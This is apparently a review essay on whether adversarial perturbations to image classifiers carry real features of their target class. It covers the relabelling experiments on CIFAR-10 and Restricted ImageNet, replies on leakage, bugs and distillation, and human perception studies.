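Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test pictures follow those proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%, although training on the relabelled sets should not favour that prediction.

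In the random version, the draw for a picture's new label includes the true class, so the picture's visible content gives no information about that label. Only the perturbation does, but it might include weak traces of features that people could see.

The fixed version uses the next class in the list as the target, so every altered dog is labelled "frog" and every altered frog is labelled "horse". Visible features now predict the new label perfectly in training, but they mislead the network at test time. A network that has learned to call anything frog-shaped a "horse" will get real frogs wrong, unless it has also learned the frog's faint features from the altered dogs and these outweigh the visible ones. The fixed version is therefore the stricter test, and its score of 43.7% is strong evidence even though it is the lower of the two.

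An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* measures whether a network learns the target's features from the perturbations or the visible features of the original pictures. The network trained on fixed targets gave the correct class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the next class in the list for 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%. Perturbations this small hardly change the robust network's predictions, so they carry little of the target and the new network learns the visible features.

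The fixed test gives more evidence about similar targets than about remote ones, because in the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, the original class and the target are both animals or both vehicles in eight of the ten cases. None of the experiments used the least-likely class as the target.

### Leakage, bugs and copying

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) asked how much of the accuracy could come from robust features that had leaked into the perturbations. This effect is different from label leaking in adversarial training. Goh trained a linear model on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. The model scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures when the training targets were random, and 6.81%, below chance, when they were fixed.

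Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The correct total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for more than a third of the accuracy, and a more complex model might reveal more leakage. The result for random targets is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but Goh found no leakage with fixed targets.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed and wrote that this concern was one of their main reasons for making the fixed version. They explained the leak with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but nudging each picture slightly towards its new label restores a little of it. With fixed targets, the feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a small nudge can't reverse that.

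Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations teach a new network nothing useful. His attack minimises

$$J_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{f_i}(x', y)$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture. The first term pushes the network under attack, $f$, towards the target $t$. The second keeps ten other networks, which differ from $f$ in their random starting weights, on the true class $y$. The table compares this attack with standard PGD on CIFAR-10, with fixed targets and ε = 8.

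| Measurement | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Target reached on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled pictures: correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on relabelled pictures: next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks nearly always succeed within the same budget, but only PGD's perturbations contain much that another network can use. Whether an image pushed towards "airliner" contains any features of an airliner depends on how the attacker found the perturbation.

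Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value. But overfitting made a ResNet-18 vulnerable. After it was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture.

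Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so removing the bugs won't remove adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary pictures. This supports their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same features. In their own tests, attacks transferred best to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled pictures. If this holds generally, the least-likely-class perturbations of 2016, which transferred poorly, probably contained few features of their target classes that other networks could recognise.

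Another part of the reply is less convincing. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD had leaked only a small amount of the faint, non-robust features, the new network would still mostly follow the visible ones. Their network instead favored the faint features, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's run with standard PGD, the network favored the visible features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it favored the faint features again, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%. Which kind the network favors evidently depends on the attack's settings. Still, 23.7% is well above what a network relying on misleading visible features would score, so the faint features were present.

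Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. They had proposed that it copies features. If one network associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network learns this association from the first one's labels, the second will classify some real frogs correctly because the association holds in real pictures.

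### What kind of features they are

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both explanations. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for perturbations that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without using non-robust features.

Non-robust features may be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Nakkiran gives a cruder example, which also fits the airliner, in which a perturbation from "dog" to "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer because planes usually appear against the sky.

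Researchers also dispute how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises that paper as concluding that the features are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labels. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because ordinary image classifiers learn from labels.

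*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical and biological images, instead of everyday photographs, and reaches the conclusion in its title. To a specialist, the training images would look like ordinary scans labelled with the wrong diagnoses.

### Blue heads and white bellies

Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, looked for the target's features among attributes that people can name. They attacked a ResNet-152 with the untargeted iterative sign method, then used a second model to predict these attributes from the network's internal features. For a clean picture of a painted bunting, the predicted attributes included a red belly and a blue head. After the attack, the network classified the bird as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes included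 a white belly and a white head.

The second model uses the features of the network under attack, so its attributes would tend to follow that network's error even if the picture had not acquired a white belly. Gulshad and colleagues also ran a separate object detector to find the attributes in the picture. It found those that the true and wrong classes shared, but not those that belonged only to the wrong class, because they weren't visible in the picture.

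At the smallest perturbation budget, 0.01, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, but only from 93.5% to 70.5% on AwA, which covers 50 kinds of animals. A classifier that chose the class from the predicted attributes lost about 20 points on both.

Gulshad and colleagues measured how far the attack moved the predicted attributes and compared this with the distance between the listed attributes of the true and wrong classes. For the animals, the predicted attributes moved less than that distance, so they shifted towards the wrong class without reaching it. For the birds, the two distances were similar.

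Gulshad and colleagues conclude that confusing fine-grained classes takes a large change in attributes because those classes share so many, while a few changes are enough to confuse coarse ones. But related species also have similar lists of attributes, so a shift that covers the whole distance between two species can still be small in absolute terms. Birds also tended to be misclassified as similar species more than animals were as similar classes. Since the attack was untargeted, the study can't show how far the attributes would move towards a remote class chosen in advance.

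### Whether people notice the target

If a perturbation carries real features of its target class, people might respond to them too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate a network's label for an adversarial image, including images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes this. It reports that people agreed only weakly with networks and that agreement varied greatly from person to person and image to image. It attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from cues such as colour and to the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

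Many of those images were visibly strange, whereas *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary photographs with faint perturbations. In a preliminary experiment with ε = 32, each of 38 people saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds and had to choose between the true class and the target, such as dog and cat. They chose the target 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was upside down. However, a perturbation of that size may also hide important parts of the picture.

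The main experiments removed the time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". The original photograph showed neither. In some questions they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the less distorted picture would have given the same answer to both questions.

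People chose the version that matched the question more often than chance. At ε = 2 they did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations. Across all four budgets, the average was 5 to 7 points above chance (50%), and the effect grew with the budget. It appeared for all four pairs of targets (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock).

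The effect is reliable but very small. Viewers asked to name what was in a picture made few mistakes, even at ε = 16. In the experiment, viewers leaned only slightly towards the target class, and they did so when the visible content did not help them answer. This lean could come from simple cues such as colour or texture, but such a cue would still be a feature of the target class if it goes with that class in real pictures.

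In another experiment at ε = 16, people compared perturbations from vision transformers and convolutional networks and chose which looked more like the target class. They chose the transformers' version 10 to 13 points more often than chance. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges.

### Perturbations from robust networks

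Perturbations have much larger effects when they are made using adversarially trained networks and much larger budgets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 30 on the 0–1 pixel scale. If spread evenly, a perturbation of that maximum size would change each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale.

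Gaziv and colleagues used a budget of 30, ten times what Ilyas and colleagues used for the same dataset. They note that studies of attacks typically stay at 3 or below, but they chose 30 because people can still recognise pictures with random noise of that size. The supplement to the published version of their paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives the median distance between two natural pictures as about 132.

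With untargeted perturbations from a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. With targeted ones, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Neither perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 nor blending in part of a real picture of the target class within the same budget made people more likely to choose that class. It took about twice as much perturbation to produce the same error rate in people as in a similar robust network.

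Here the perturbation clearly carries features of its target, because people see them. *L-WISE* (2024) suggests that these features could be called "hallucinations", since they show objects that were not in the photographed scene. It uses the same technique in the other direction, strengthening a picture's true class to help people learn to recognise difficult categories. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues went on to steer neurons in the macaque visual system.

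Reznik and colleagues ran an online experiment with people in 2026 and concluded that an adversarially robust network doesn't necessarily categorise images as people do.

### Near and remote targets for people

As with networks, making people choose a wrong category was easier (90%) than making them choose a particular one (60%). Gaziv and colleagues infer that small changes can make a typical picture look like several other categories, but not always like every other category.

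When the images were made from random noise, the targeted rate rose to 70%, perhaps because the target no longer had to compete with an animal already in the picture. But many of these images didn't look convincing, so some viewers may have been choosing the least bad of nine options.

Neither human study measures how much harder it is to influence people toward a remote class than toward a similar one. Veerabadran and colleagues' targets were unrelated to the photograph, so remote classes can influence people at least slightly, but the experiment included no similar targets for comparison. Gaziv and colleagues moved pictures between groups as different as dogs and crabs, but all nine groups were animals, so the study did not test a change from an animal to an object, such as husky to airliner.

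*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images designed to make people unsure which of two labels applies. Its examples of the most successful pairs are crab and insect, frog and turtle, and bird and monkey. Crabs look somewhat like insects, and frogs somewhat like turtles, but birds don't look like monkeys.
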